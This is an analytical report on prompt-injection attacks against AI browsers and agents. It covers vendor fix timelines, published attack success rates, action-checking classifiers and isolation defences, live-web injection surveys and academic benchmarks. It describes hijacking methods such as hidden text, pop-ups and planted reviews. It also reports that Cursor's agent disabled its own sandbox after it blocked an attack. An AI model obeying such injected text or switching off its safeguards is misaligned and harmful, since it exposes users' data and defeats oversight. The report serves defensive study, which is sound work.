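Little has been published about how quickly vendors fixed these flaws. The table covers one or two reports for each of the four browsers. The dates come from the researchers' timelines, except those for Opera's fix, which come from Opera.

| Browser and attack | Reported in 2025 | Days to first fix | Outside retest | How the vendor classed the report |
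|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | 25 July | 2 | Yes, fix incomplete | Acknowledged as a vulnerability |
| Comet, faint text in screenshots | 1 October | Not recorded | None published | Not recorded |
| Fellou, visible text | 20 August | Not recorded | None published | Not recorded |
| Opera Neon, transparent text | 14 October | 6 | Yes, attack no longer worked | "Not Applicable", then reopened and rated low-risk |
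| Atlas, puzzle page | 30 October | Fixed, date not given | Not stated | Not recorded |

Chaikin and Sahib found the faster of the two dated fixes incomplete. Opera took longer mostly because it mistakenly rejected the report, so the number of days to a fix may mainly reflect how soon someone at the company read it.

The Atlas row comes from a report by LayerX, because none of the demonstrations from the browser's launch week has a recorded fix date.

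### Anthropic's attack rates for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic has published attack rates for its Chrome extension since it announced the pilot in August 2025. In its first tests, which comprised 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded without mitigations and 11.2 per cent succeeded with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate".

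The 11.2 per cent figure applied to an autonomous mode that Anthropic advised against using. By default, users controlled which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive.

In November, Anthropic reported a harder test, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. With no safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0 per cent of the attacks it encountered. The rate was 7.6 per cent with the safeguards from the pilot and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The pilot's safeguards had roughly halved the success rate in August, but they made little difference against this attacker.

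The 1.4 per cent is a share of attempts, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. In a separate benchmark by Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, but the success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. The actual rate was lower, evidently because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while others were much easier to attack.

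By August 2026, when the extension became available on every paid plan, Anthropic had retired its original test. No attack in that test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* instead reports results on stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them.

| Model and test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
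|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 test | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5, 2026 test | 17.6% | 16.7% (those available in November 2025) |
| Opus 5, 2026 test | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, 2026 test | Not given | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that, with the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks succeeded about 12 times as often on the new test as on the old one. Anthropic had also changed its grading and turned on extended thinking, which gives the model time to reason before it acts, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 1.4 per cent figure from November understated the risk from attacks that professionals could write.

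Opus 5 is clearly more resistant than Opus 4.5, since both faced the new test, but its zero attack success rate might not hold on a later test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model's system card also gives a zero rate across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

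Rates for browsing also do not apply to agents that control a whole computer. VentureBeat reports figures for an agent working through a graphical interface, from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

### What now checks Claude's actions

The extension has two safeguards beyond Claude's training. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan each page or email as it reaches Claude and warn Claude when they find a likely injection. A classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if the two do not match.

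The probes alone did little to protect Opus 4.5 on the 2026 test. Anthropic's results for the newer models combine the probes and the classifier, so the contribution of each is unclear. Checking actions is still a sensible addition because it can stop an attack even if nothing recognised the payload.

Anthropic has also used the classifier to replace some human approval. Claude in Chrome can now approve actions it judges safe, although users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. According to Anthropic's safety page, the automated check can see the latest screenshot. This gives it useful context, but text on a malicious page could then reach the checker as well as the agent.

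### Google's checker and site lists

Google separated its checker more strictly from page content. In late 2025 it described a "user alignment critic" for Chrome's agent, a second model that examines proposed actions and is isolated from untrusted content. According to Google Cloud, the critic sees only metadata about the action, which it compares with the user's goal. Google says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, the DeepMind design Willison had considered credible.

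If the critic rejects an action, Chrome does not carry it out. CyberInsider reports that the agent must then make a new plan or return control to the user. A page can still mislead the main model, but its text does not reach the critic directly. Because the critic gets so little information, it may be better at judging where the agent is going than what the agent is about to write there.

Google also limits which sites the agent can reach during a task, using one list of sites it may only read and another of sites where it may also act. For a Reddit summary, Reddit could be on the read-only list and Gmail on neither. This restores some of the separation between sites that the same-origin policy imposes on scripts, and ordinary code can enforce the lists. But the protection depends on the process that decides which sites are relevant, so a payload that could influence that process could get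 Gmail added.

Chrome's agent also asks users for confirmation, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. This gives them a chance to catch an action that fits the task and gets past the critic.

### Brave's separate profile

Brave's main protection is the separate profile, which has none of the user's cookies or logins and does not depend on judging actions. According to Brave's help page, this isolation protects existing sessions even if the other defences fail.

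Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) helps explain why this is a good place to intervene. It divides an attack into three parts: injected text enters the agent's conversation, private data enters it from the user's accounts, and the agent sends the conversation to an outside server. An attacker who can do only the first may mislead the user, and one who can also do the third may get a chat history. Stealing the contents of an inbox requires all three. Brave's profile removes most of the private data from the second part.

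Trail of Bits also warns that many AI browsers are built on versions of Chromium, an open-source browser, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An injection could lead the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched bug and takes over the browser. A separate profile might then offer much less protection, because the browser keeps the profiles apart.

### Which attacks these defences would have interrupted

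The vendors did not publish tests of their new defences against the original demonstrations, so the table gives likely results inferred from how the attacks and defences work.

| Attack | Anthropic's action check | Google's critic and site lists | Brave's separate profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment (Comet), visible text (Fellou) | Probably, when the agent tried to open Gmail | Yes, if Gmail was off the lists | Yes, if the profile had no Gmail login |
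| Faint text in a screenshot (Comet), transparent text (Neon) | Probably, when the agent tried to open the account page | Yes, if the account page was off the lists | Yes, if the profile had no login for that account |
| Instructions in a link (Comet) | Doubtful, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's request | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only if the agent had no connected email or calendar |
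| Grey text in a Google Doc (Atlas) | No, because the agent only wrote an answer | No | No |
| Clipboard buttons (Atlas) | No, because clicking fitted the task | No | No |

All three designs do well against the attacks in the first two rows, where the agent went somewhere the user's request gave it no reason to go. Anthropic's probes might also have caught the text in the Google Doc, the only one of the last three attacks in which a page contained instructions for the model.

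Google and Brave would find it harder to stop the emailed resignation letter in OpenAI's example by limiting the agent's access, because the agent needed the inbox to do the user's task.

### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack that worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six agents copied login details from a GitHub repository and gave them to the attacker after a malicious page presented this as a step in a game. LayerX used a text file in a controlled environment, so no real user lost anything.

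Mascellino reported the findings on 24 June, but most of the evidence was older. LayerX had reported to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma ten days later, and to Anthropic in January 2026. The test therefore shows what these products did around the turn of the year, and that their vendors had done little in response by June.

LayerX lists only the Atlas flaw as fixed, and OpenAI then shut down Atlas in August. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX says the patch failed.

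Anthropic's failure is striking because attacks had succeeded only 1.4 per cent of the time in its November test. Both results can be right, because a test averages over many attacks, while LayerX needed only one that worked and does not say how many it tried. LayerX published before Anthropic announced the classifier for the extension's autonomous actions, so this result does not show how the newer version would perform.

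The game could also be difficult for that classifier, because the user had asked the agent to solve a puzzle and the page made the theft look like part of the solution. Google's site lists seem better suited to stopping this attack, since a puzzle on one website gives the agent no obvious reason to read a private GitHub repository. LayerX recommended the simpler remedy of asking the user before the agent reads data from a logged-in account.

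### Brave's reports on Tabstack and Cotypist

Brave found the same weakness in two very different products in 2026. The first was Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service that developers use to let AI agents browse the web. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test in which researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing invisible text. The agent instead went to an attacker's form, entered the conversation history and submitted it.

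The demonstration exposed little more than a request for a summary because the conversation had barely started. A longer task could have put more sensitive material in the conversation history. Tabstack had a setting that let developers restrict the agent's behaviour with plain-language instructions, but it was off by default.

Brave reported the flaw on 13 May, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June, 19 days after the report, and Brave independently verified it. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes new isolation boundaries in the software behind the service. This is a much better record than most of the AI browser vendors have, because Mozilla publicly described the kind of change it made and Brave checked the result.

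The second product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as someone types on a Mac. Although its model runs on the user's own computer, instructions in a local document could still distort its suggestions or make it suggest the user's credentials. The possible harm is smaller because Cotypist cannot act by itself and the user has to press a key to accept a suggestion. Its developers confirmed the problem on 2 June, and Brave's timeline lists no fix.

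### Coding assistants and the trust prompt

AI coding assistants increasingly have built-in browsers for previewing projects or reading pages. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes research by Forever Security, published in October 2026, that found serious flaws in five of these browsers.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a file in a malicious project could let that file read other files across the developer's disk. GitHub Copilot could display a false web address above a fake login page. These were largely conventional browser flaws, but the attack on Cursor was a prompt injection. A page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved it with a single keypress.

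Cursor's sandbox, which is supposed to limit what a command can do, initially blocked the attack. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Rehberger had seen something similar in 2024, when Claude solved problems that were keeping his program from carrying out an attack. The Cursor attack did not succeed every time.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports. Both pointed to Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. A reasonable argument for this position is that software projects often contain code that developers run on their own machines, and a vendor can't protect them from every project they choose to trust.

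But the trust prompt asks for one broad decision before the developer has seen what the project will do. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, said an assistant is unusable without that trust, so everyone accepts, and "that prompt provides zero protection to the user." He probably goes too far, since some people may refuse a project they find suspicious. Still, a developer who trusts a project in order to work on a financial report has not knowingly agreed to let a file in that project read their login keys. Anthropic also weakened its case by accepting a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after the Forever report, which Anthropic rejected.

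Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of 27 July. GitHub repaired Copilot before Forever filed a report. Cursor shipped its fix three weeks after hearing from the researchers but never answered them.

### Injections on live websites

Researchers demonstrated all these attacks in tests. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead looked for injections that other people had already put on websites, and published its findings in March 2026 as *Fooling AI Agents*.

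One page selling supposed military glasses contained 24 injection attempts, apparently written to make an AI system approve the scam as an advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a payment account or delete a database. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively using the technique, but wrote that it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

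The most common purpose was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation at 9.5 per cent. The data destruction figure may overstate the danger, because Unit 42 classified pages by the instructions they contained, not by whether any agent could carry them out. Someone who writes "delete your database" in a page's code may be joking or trying to annoy scrapers.

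Visible text accounted for 37.8 per cent of the delivery methods Unit 42 found, more than any single method of hiding text. Some of it was in page footers, where few people would read it. A defence that looks only for hidden text would miss a large share of these attacks. Khodayari and colleagues had found about 70 per cent of instructions in places that browsers do not display, but the two groups collected their pages differently, so the difference does not show that attackers are moving towards visible text.

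Unit 42 begins its article with a visible note telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. The note is harmless, but a detector that blocked every page with text addressed to an AI would block the article.

Google and the security company Forcepoint reported their own evidence in April. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. The search left out social media, so it would probably have missed a comment like the one Brave used on Reddit.

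These surveys show that people are planting instructions for AI systems, sometimes with criminal aims. They are much weaker evidence of how many browser users have lost data, because scanning websites can reveal planted instructions but not what happened when an agent read them.

### Why the UK's security agency expects the problem to last

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that vendors will ever eliminate these attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares them with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text in a form and a database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but they cannot do this inside a language model.

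The NCSC's technical director for platforms research treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk and impact when the deputy is a language model. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Anthropic's recent results are a fair challenge to part of this. Training and detection have reduced attack success rates on its tests far more than many critics would have predicted in 2025. But a very low rate is compatible with the NCSC's position that no one can guarantee zero, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target".

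David C recommends putting most effort into limits that do not rely on a language model. He favours a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that had read a stranger's Reddit comment could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do, so it could not open the user's Gmail. The rule would also stop an agent from reading a stranger's email and then replying from the user's account, so vendors would have to give up some of the features they most want to sell.

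He also suggests monitoring failed actions, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and he advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He worries more that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. Developers had a reliable fix, but it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made those attacks rare.

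## What academic evaluations assume about the attacker

The researchers who hijacked Comet, Atlas and the other AI browsers mostly showed that an attack could work, without reporting how often it did. Academic evaluations run many prepared attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Each evaluation defines success in its own way. The rate also depends heavily on what the researchers allow the attacker to do, which varies widely across five evaluations from 2024 and 2025.

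Two of the evaluations added content to pages or screens that other researchers had already prepared. *EIA* (environmental injection attack; Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) inserted form fields into saved copies of real web pages. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) showed pop-ups to agents working through 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks.

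The other three used working imitations of websites. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) placed instructions on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used 306 test pages that resembled Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging service. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connected a Linux desktop to copies of a forum, a chat program and a file-sharing service, so that text on a website could lead the agent to damage files on the computer.

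The table gives the main setting of each evaluation. Several also ran variations.

| Evaluation | What the attacker controls | Does the attacker know the user's task? | Where the agent starts | Can a person see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | The site's code | No | At one step of a task, on a saved page | No |
| Pop-ups | Pop-ups in the agent's view | Yes | At the beginning of the task | Yes |
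| WASP | One issue or post | Yes | Sent to the page with the payload | Yes |
| VPI-Bench | A pop-up, chat message or email | No | On the page with the payload, or told to open it | Yes |
| RedTeamCUA | A comment, chat message or shared file | No, but the tests assume a correct guess | On the page with the payload | Yes |

### How much of the website the attacker controls

In EIA, the attacker can change the code of the site the user is visiting. Liao, Mo and colleagues suggest that the site might have a dishonest developer, or an honest one who uses a software library that somebody has tampered with. The attacker adds a transparent form field, and the agent types the user's name, email address or card details into it.

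The test used 177 steps taken from ordinary web tasks. With GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, the agent gave away the data in up to 70 per cent of the steps. It reached that rate when a copy of the real field was just above the original, but the rate was only 4 per cent when the copy was at the bottom of the page.

Evtimov and colleagues object that this gives the attacker too much power. Someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every customer without hijacking an agent. They are right about the 70 per cent figure, and Liao, Mo and colleagues accept that conventional attacks can steal details users type into a page. But an agent also holds the user's full request, which may describe a whole trip, including dates and means of transport. A person would never type that request into the site, so the attacker has to go through the agent to get it.

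Stealing the full request, which required an agent, was much harder. The agent, SeeAct, used only a screenshot to decide what to type, then consulted the page's code to find the right field. Transparent text therefore had no effect on the decision, and the success rate was zero. Liao, Mo and colleagues then made the text faintly visible, at 20 per cent opacity, and got the full request in at most 16 per cent of steps. EIA's best-known figure is for the easier theft, which didn't require an agent.

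Zhang and colleagues also assume a fairly powerful attacker. They suggest that an attacker could buy advertising space, exploit a flaw that lets a script run on the site, or email a clickable image. All three are plausible, but in their test they went further and added a pop-up to the agent's view whenever there was room. An advertiser can't normally follow an agent from page to page or appear over its desktop programs.

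The attacker in VPI-Bench used pop-ups on the imitation shopping, travel and news sites, and ordinary messages on the email and chat sites. Cao and colleagues write that none of this requires breaking into a platform, since sellers control their own shop pages and anyone can send an email. This is convincing for email and chat but less so for the pop-ups, because a large shopping site is unlikely to let a seller cover the page with one.

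In WASP and RedTeamCUA, the attacker can write only where ordinary users can write. On the GitLab copy, for example, the attacker can open an issue but can't change the layout or edit anyone else's comments. *Prismata* (2026) calls this kind of attack cross-site prompting, by analogy with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted site to deliver malicious code. In its example, a user asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop, and a stranger's review of the bow contains a payload that makes the agent leak the user's card details.

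### What the attacker knows about the user's task

An instruction is more persuasive if it seems to be part of the user's task. By default, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the user's request and put a short summary of it in the pop-up. They also tested pop-ups from an attacker who had to guess the request from the screen, and pop-ups with a fake virus warning unrelated to the request.

| Agent and tasks | Actual request | Guessed request | Fake virus warning |
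|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, screenshots only | 93.3% | 53.9% | 90.0% |
| Desktop tasks, screenshots and accessibility tree | 91.8% | 34.4% | 58.3% |
| Web tasks, screenshots and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 8.0% | 1.1% |

The first two rows show results for GPT-4 Turbo and the third for GPT-4o, so the difference between desktop and web tasks may be partly due to the model. Within each row, though, only the wording changed. On web tasks, the attack lost most of its effectiveness when the attacker did not know the request.

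WASP also assumes in its main results that the attacker knows the user's task. When Evtimov and colleagues removed this knowledge, the payload diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the task in 32 per cent of cases, down from 50, and GPT-4o in 7 per cent, down from 23. The assumption can be realistic, because someone who opens an issue on GitLab can reasonably expect the next visitor to comment on it.

Liao, Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who never sees the user's request and guesses it from the page. For example, the attacker might post a comment with harmful steps in a discussion about installing a program. The tests cover only cases in which the user has asked for help with that program, so they measure how dangerous an attack is when the guess is right, but not how often a real attacker would guess correctly.

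The attacker in VPI-Bench knows nothing about the user's task, but that task still affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 97 per cent of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, and 17 per cent of the time when the user asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to adopt an instruction that resembles the user's task.

That explanation makes sense, but it doesn't mean summaries are safe. On the imitation BBC site, the user also asked for a summary, and the browser-only agents, including one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the attacker's task at least 94 per cent of the time. The payload on that site was a pop-up, which may have been harder to ignore than an email.

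### Whether the agent reaches and reads the payload

An agent can escape an attack just by failing to reach the page with the payload. In early trials, Liao, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to find that page. To avoid counting these failures as resistance, they used prepared actions in their main test to take each agent straight there.

They also ran 50 of their tasks from the beginning, to see how much this mattered.

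| Agent | Placed on the page with the payload | Started from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with its checks approved automatically | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 of the 50 tasks. It reached the page but ignored the payload in only three, and in another seven it tried to carry out the attack but could not finish. The attack's lower success rate was therefore mostly due to poor navigation, which developers were already working to improve.

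An agent on the right page may still have no reason to read the payload. In one of WASP's two GitLab tasks, the user asks the agent to post a comment saying the user is working on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the payload. In its revised test, the user asks for one comment if the description mentions critical data loss and a different one if it doesn't. The paper also replaces WASP's conspicuous issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", with titles that match the issue.

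People could see the attack text in the main tests of every evaluation except EIA. That would be a serious weakness against a careful user, but these tests assume that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent meant to work unsupervised should be able to ignore a pop-up that an experienced person would ignore. This is a fair standard for the agent, but it leaves out the cases in which a person would notice the text and stop the attack.

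### Why hijacking and completion give different rates

An agent can abandon the user's task without achieving what the attacker wanted, so Evtimov and colleagues measure these outcomes separately. For the intermediate rate, GPT-4o judges from a record of the agent's reasoning and actions whether the payload diverted the agent from its task. For the end-to-end rate, a program checks the website afterwards to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project or changing an email address.

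WASP combines 21 attacker goals, two user tasks for each site and two ways of writing the payload, which makes 84 cases. The payload diverted agents in 17 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, but no agent completed the attacker's goal in more than 17 per cent. In one failed attack, the user had asked GPT-4o to comment on an issue, and the payload contained an instruction to make the user's profile public. The agent opened the profile settings, then lost track of the attacker's instruction and went back to the user's task. It had also lost the address of the issue, so it completed neither task.

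In another case, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a Reddit post. The agent followed a link to the account settings, typed in the attacker's email address and saved it. The attack took only a few steps, but the agent had to get each one right.

The end-to-end rate is the product of two quantities:

success rate = share of cases hijacked × share of hijacked cases completed

VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA similarly distinguish attempts at the attacker's task from successes. The last column below is calculated from the other two and allows only a rough comparison, because the evaluations use different judges and slightly different definitions of an attempt.

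| Test and model | Diverted or attempted | Completed | Share of hijacked cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| WASP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| WASP, o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| RedTeamCUA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| VPI-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 97% |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hijacked, it completed the attacker's goal in 7 per cent of cases in WASP and 97 per cent in RedTeamCUA, so the completion rate depends partly on the test. WASP required Claude to open a browser and log in before it could do anything else, and an earlier Claude model with the same set-up finished only 2 per cent of ordinary tasks on WASP's two sites. RedTeamCUA started Claude directly on the page, and many of the attacker's goals in that test needed only a single command.

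Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal within a single evaluation. Liao, Jones and colleagues found that no agent in their main test stole a local file through the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o tried in 88 per cent of the forum cases. Theft required the agent to find the file, copy its contents and post them somewhere. Agents often succeeded in deleting a file, which was much easier.

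Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between how often agents are hijacked and how often they complete the attacker's task "security through incompetence". This protection is unreliable because it disappears as agents improve. Suppose a successor to o1 were hijacked half as often, in 43 per cent of cases, but completed the attacker's task in 39 per cent of those. The attacker would succeed as often as before, in about 17 per cent of all cases.

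A higher hijack rate does not always lead to more completed attacks. WASP uses one payload that states the attacker's goal in the page's text and another that puts it in a link's address. In one set-up, the link diverted o1 in 98 per cent of cases and the plain text in 74 per cent, but o1 completed the attack in 10 per cent of cases with the link and 24 per cent with the plain text.

Later papers don't always make clear which rate they are using. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports WASP's result as "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", a range that matches the hijack rate. A reader could easily think that attackers achieved their goals up to 86 per cent of the time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts a hijack as a success, but says so and gives caution as the reason. This is sensible when testing a defence, because the end-to-end rate would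 credit the defence with stopping attacks that failed only because the agent couldn't carry them out.

### Steps, tasks and repeated runs

Two tests may count completed attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues count steps, so their average rate of 86 per cent means that agents clicked the pop-up in 86 per cent of the steps in which one appeared. Clicking had no effect, so the agent carried on and could click another pop-up at the next step. On a real site, the first click might have opened a malicious page or started a download.

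A low click rate per step can mean a larger risk per task. On web tasks, agents clicked the pop-up with a guessed request in 8 per cent of steps. If the steps were independent, an agent would click at least once in about a third of five-step tasks (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

Liao, Jones and colleagues run each case three times and count the attack as successful if it works at least once. By this measure, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 42.9 per cent of cases, but the share of individual runs that succeeded could be anywhere from 14 to 43 per cent. The method suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the result is not directly comparable with a success rate for single attempts.

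The evaluations also differ in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. In VPI-Bench, three language models vote on whether the agent attempted and completed the attack. Their verdicts matched those of human reviewers 98 per cent of the time on attempts and 95 per cent on completion. Liao, Jones and colleagues warn that a payload can mislead a model acting as a judge, and use ordinary programs to check for completed attacks, though they still rely on GPT-4o to identify attempts.

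### Which safeguards the tests include

Most of the agents tested lacked the protections of a finished product. EIA, the pop-up study, and Evtimov and colleagues all used research software, and the last also used Anthropic's sample program for developers. RedTeamCUA is more informative about these protections because it includes OpenAI's Operator, which has warnings and confirmation prompts.

Liao, Jones and colleagues tested Operator under two opposite assumptions about its user. Attacks succeeded in 7.6 per cent of cases if the user always stopped the agent when a relevant check appeared, and in 30.9 per cent if the user always approved. Real users would probably fall in between, and Rehberger's experience of vague warnings in Operator suggests that many would press resume.

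The built-in defences of Anthropic's computer-use agent are harder to judge from VPI-Bench. Attacks on the agent succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time on every site, while attacks on an open-source browser agent without those defences often succeeded nearly every time. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the defences partly work, but the comparison is mixed when both agents run Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

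| Imitation site | Anthropic's computer-use agent | Open-source browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |

Anthropic's agent did much better against pop-ups, no better against emails and worse against chat messages. The two agents also faced different attacker tasks, some of which required access to the whole computer. Something about the pop-ups or the browser agent's harness may explain the difference just as well as Anthropic's defences do. *Harness Matters* (2026) criticises the field more broadly for findings that are often tied to specific agents, and sets out to compare security across harnesses.

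Several evaluations tested adding a warning about injections to the model's system prompt. In one WASP set-up, the warning cut the rate at which payloads diverted GPT-4o from 32 to 17 per cent. It made almost no difference in EIA, and in VPI-Bench it helped in some cases and hurt in others. A developer could reasonably include such a warning because it takes little effort to add, but could not count on it to work.

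Separate detectors also did poorly in *RedTeamCUA*, where the best caught 30 per cent of the payloads in a set of 50 difficult cases. *WAInjectBench*, a comparison of detectors for web agents, reports that they perform well against explicit instructions but poorly against subtle ones.

None of the five evaluations tested Comet or Atlas. Liao, Jones and colleagues explain that researchers have to choose between a sandbox, which keeps the attack away from real people, and a live product, which is more realistic but could cause harm. They count a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, among the live-product tests. Wang and colleagues also tested live products, and showed that Comet and Atlas carried invented personal data from one page to another. Live tests include whatever safeguards the vendor has switched on, but their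 results are hard to repeat because the vendor can change the product at any time.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

In most of these tests, the attacker writes the payload in advance and can't revise it. RedTeamCUA runs the same payload three times, which gives it more chances to succeed because the model's output varies between runs. This isn't an adaptive attack, since the text doesn't change.

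*ClawSafety* (2026) illustrates how much revising an attack can matter. Web pages were the hardest of the tested routes for getting a payload to an agent, and the attack succeeded only after 23 versions. Testing only the first version would have made the agent appear safe. The agent still had real resistance, since an attacker without the time or skill to keep revising would have failed.

This makes low rates in fixed tests hard to interpret. WASP's payloads, for example, are hand-written and fairly crude, and Evtimov and colleagues invite other researchers to write better ones. In Chen and colleagues' test of seven agents, described earlier, success rates rose sharply once the attacker could respond to each failure.

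High attack success rates in fixed tests are easier to interpret than low ones. If a crude payload already works most of the time, a better one should work even more often. The exception is a test that gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, such as knowledge of the user's exact request.

### Results for newer agents

Most of the figures above are out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced GPT-4V, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with much more capable models. Liao, Jones and colleagues later tested newer Claude models on the tasks that agents had to complete from the beginning.

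| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Cases in which the agent identified the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 |

The rise up to Opus 4.5 fits the warning about security through incompetence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the page or to finish the attack in 22 of 50 cases. Opus 4.5 failed to reach the page in only two cases and to finish the attack in only one. The newer model was better at browsing and at carrying out instructions, including the attacker's.

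Opus 4.6 was an exception. It never got lost and it finished every attack it started, but in half the cases it detected the payload and kept to the user's task. Because its resistance came from detecting attacks rather than failing to carry them out, that resistance is less likely to disappear as the model gets better at using a computer.

The 83 and 50 per cent figures come from 50 tasks that Liao, Jones and colleagues chose because attacks on earlier agents succeeded most often on them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was placed on the page, attacks succeeded in 43 per cent of all 864 cases but in every one of these 50. The selected tasks are useful for testing whether old weaknesses persist in a new model, but they overstate the attack success rate across the whole benchmark.

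In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about a tenth as often as they did against the same model in RedTeamCUA, even though Anthropic's attacker was adaptive. But the agent in RedTeamCUA controlled a whole computer and faced tasks on which earlier agents had done especially badly.

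## How the disclosed attacks compare with the academic tests

The same model can look safe in one evaluation and vulnerable in another, partly because researchers set up the attacks differently. Attack setups also differ between the public disclosures and the evaluations, often by more than they differ among the evaluations. The table compares the main disclosed attacks with the five evaluations.

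| | Disclosed attacks | Academic evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the page | One comment, issue or shared document (Comet, Operator, Atlas), or a page of the attacker's own (Claude Computer Use, Fellou, Neon) | One post, message or shared file (WASP, RedTeamCUA), pop-ups (pop-up study, VPI-Bench) or the site's code (EIA) |
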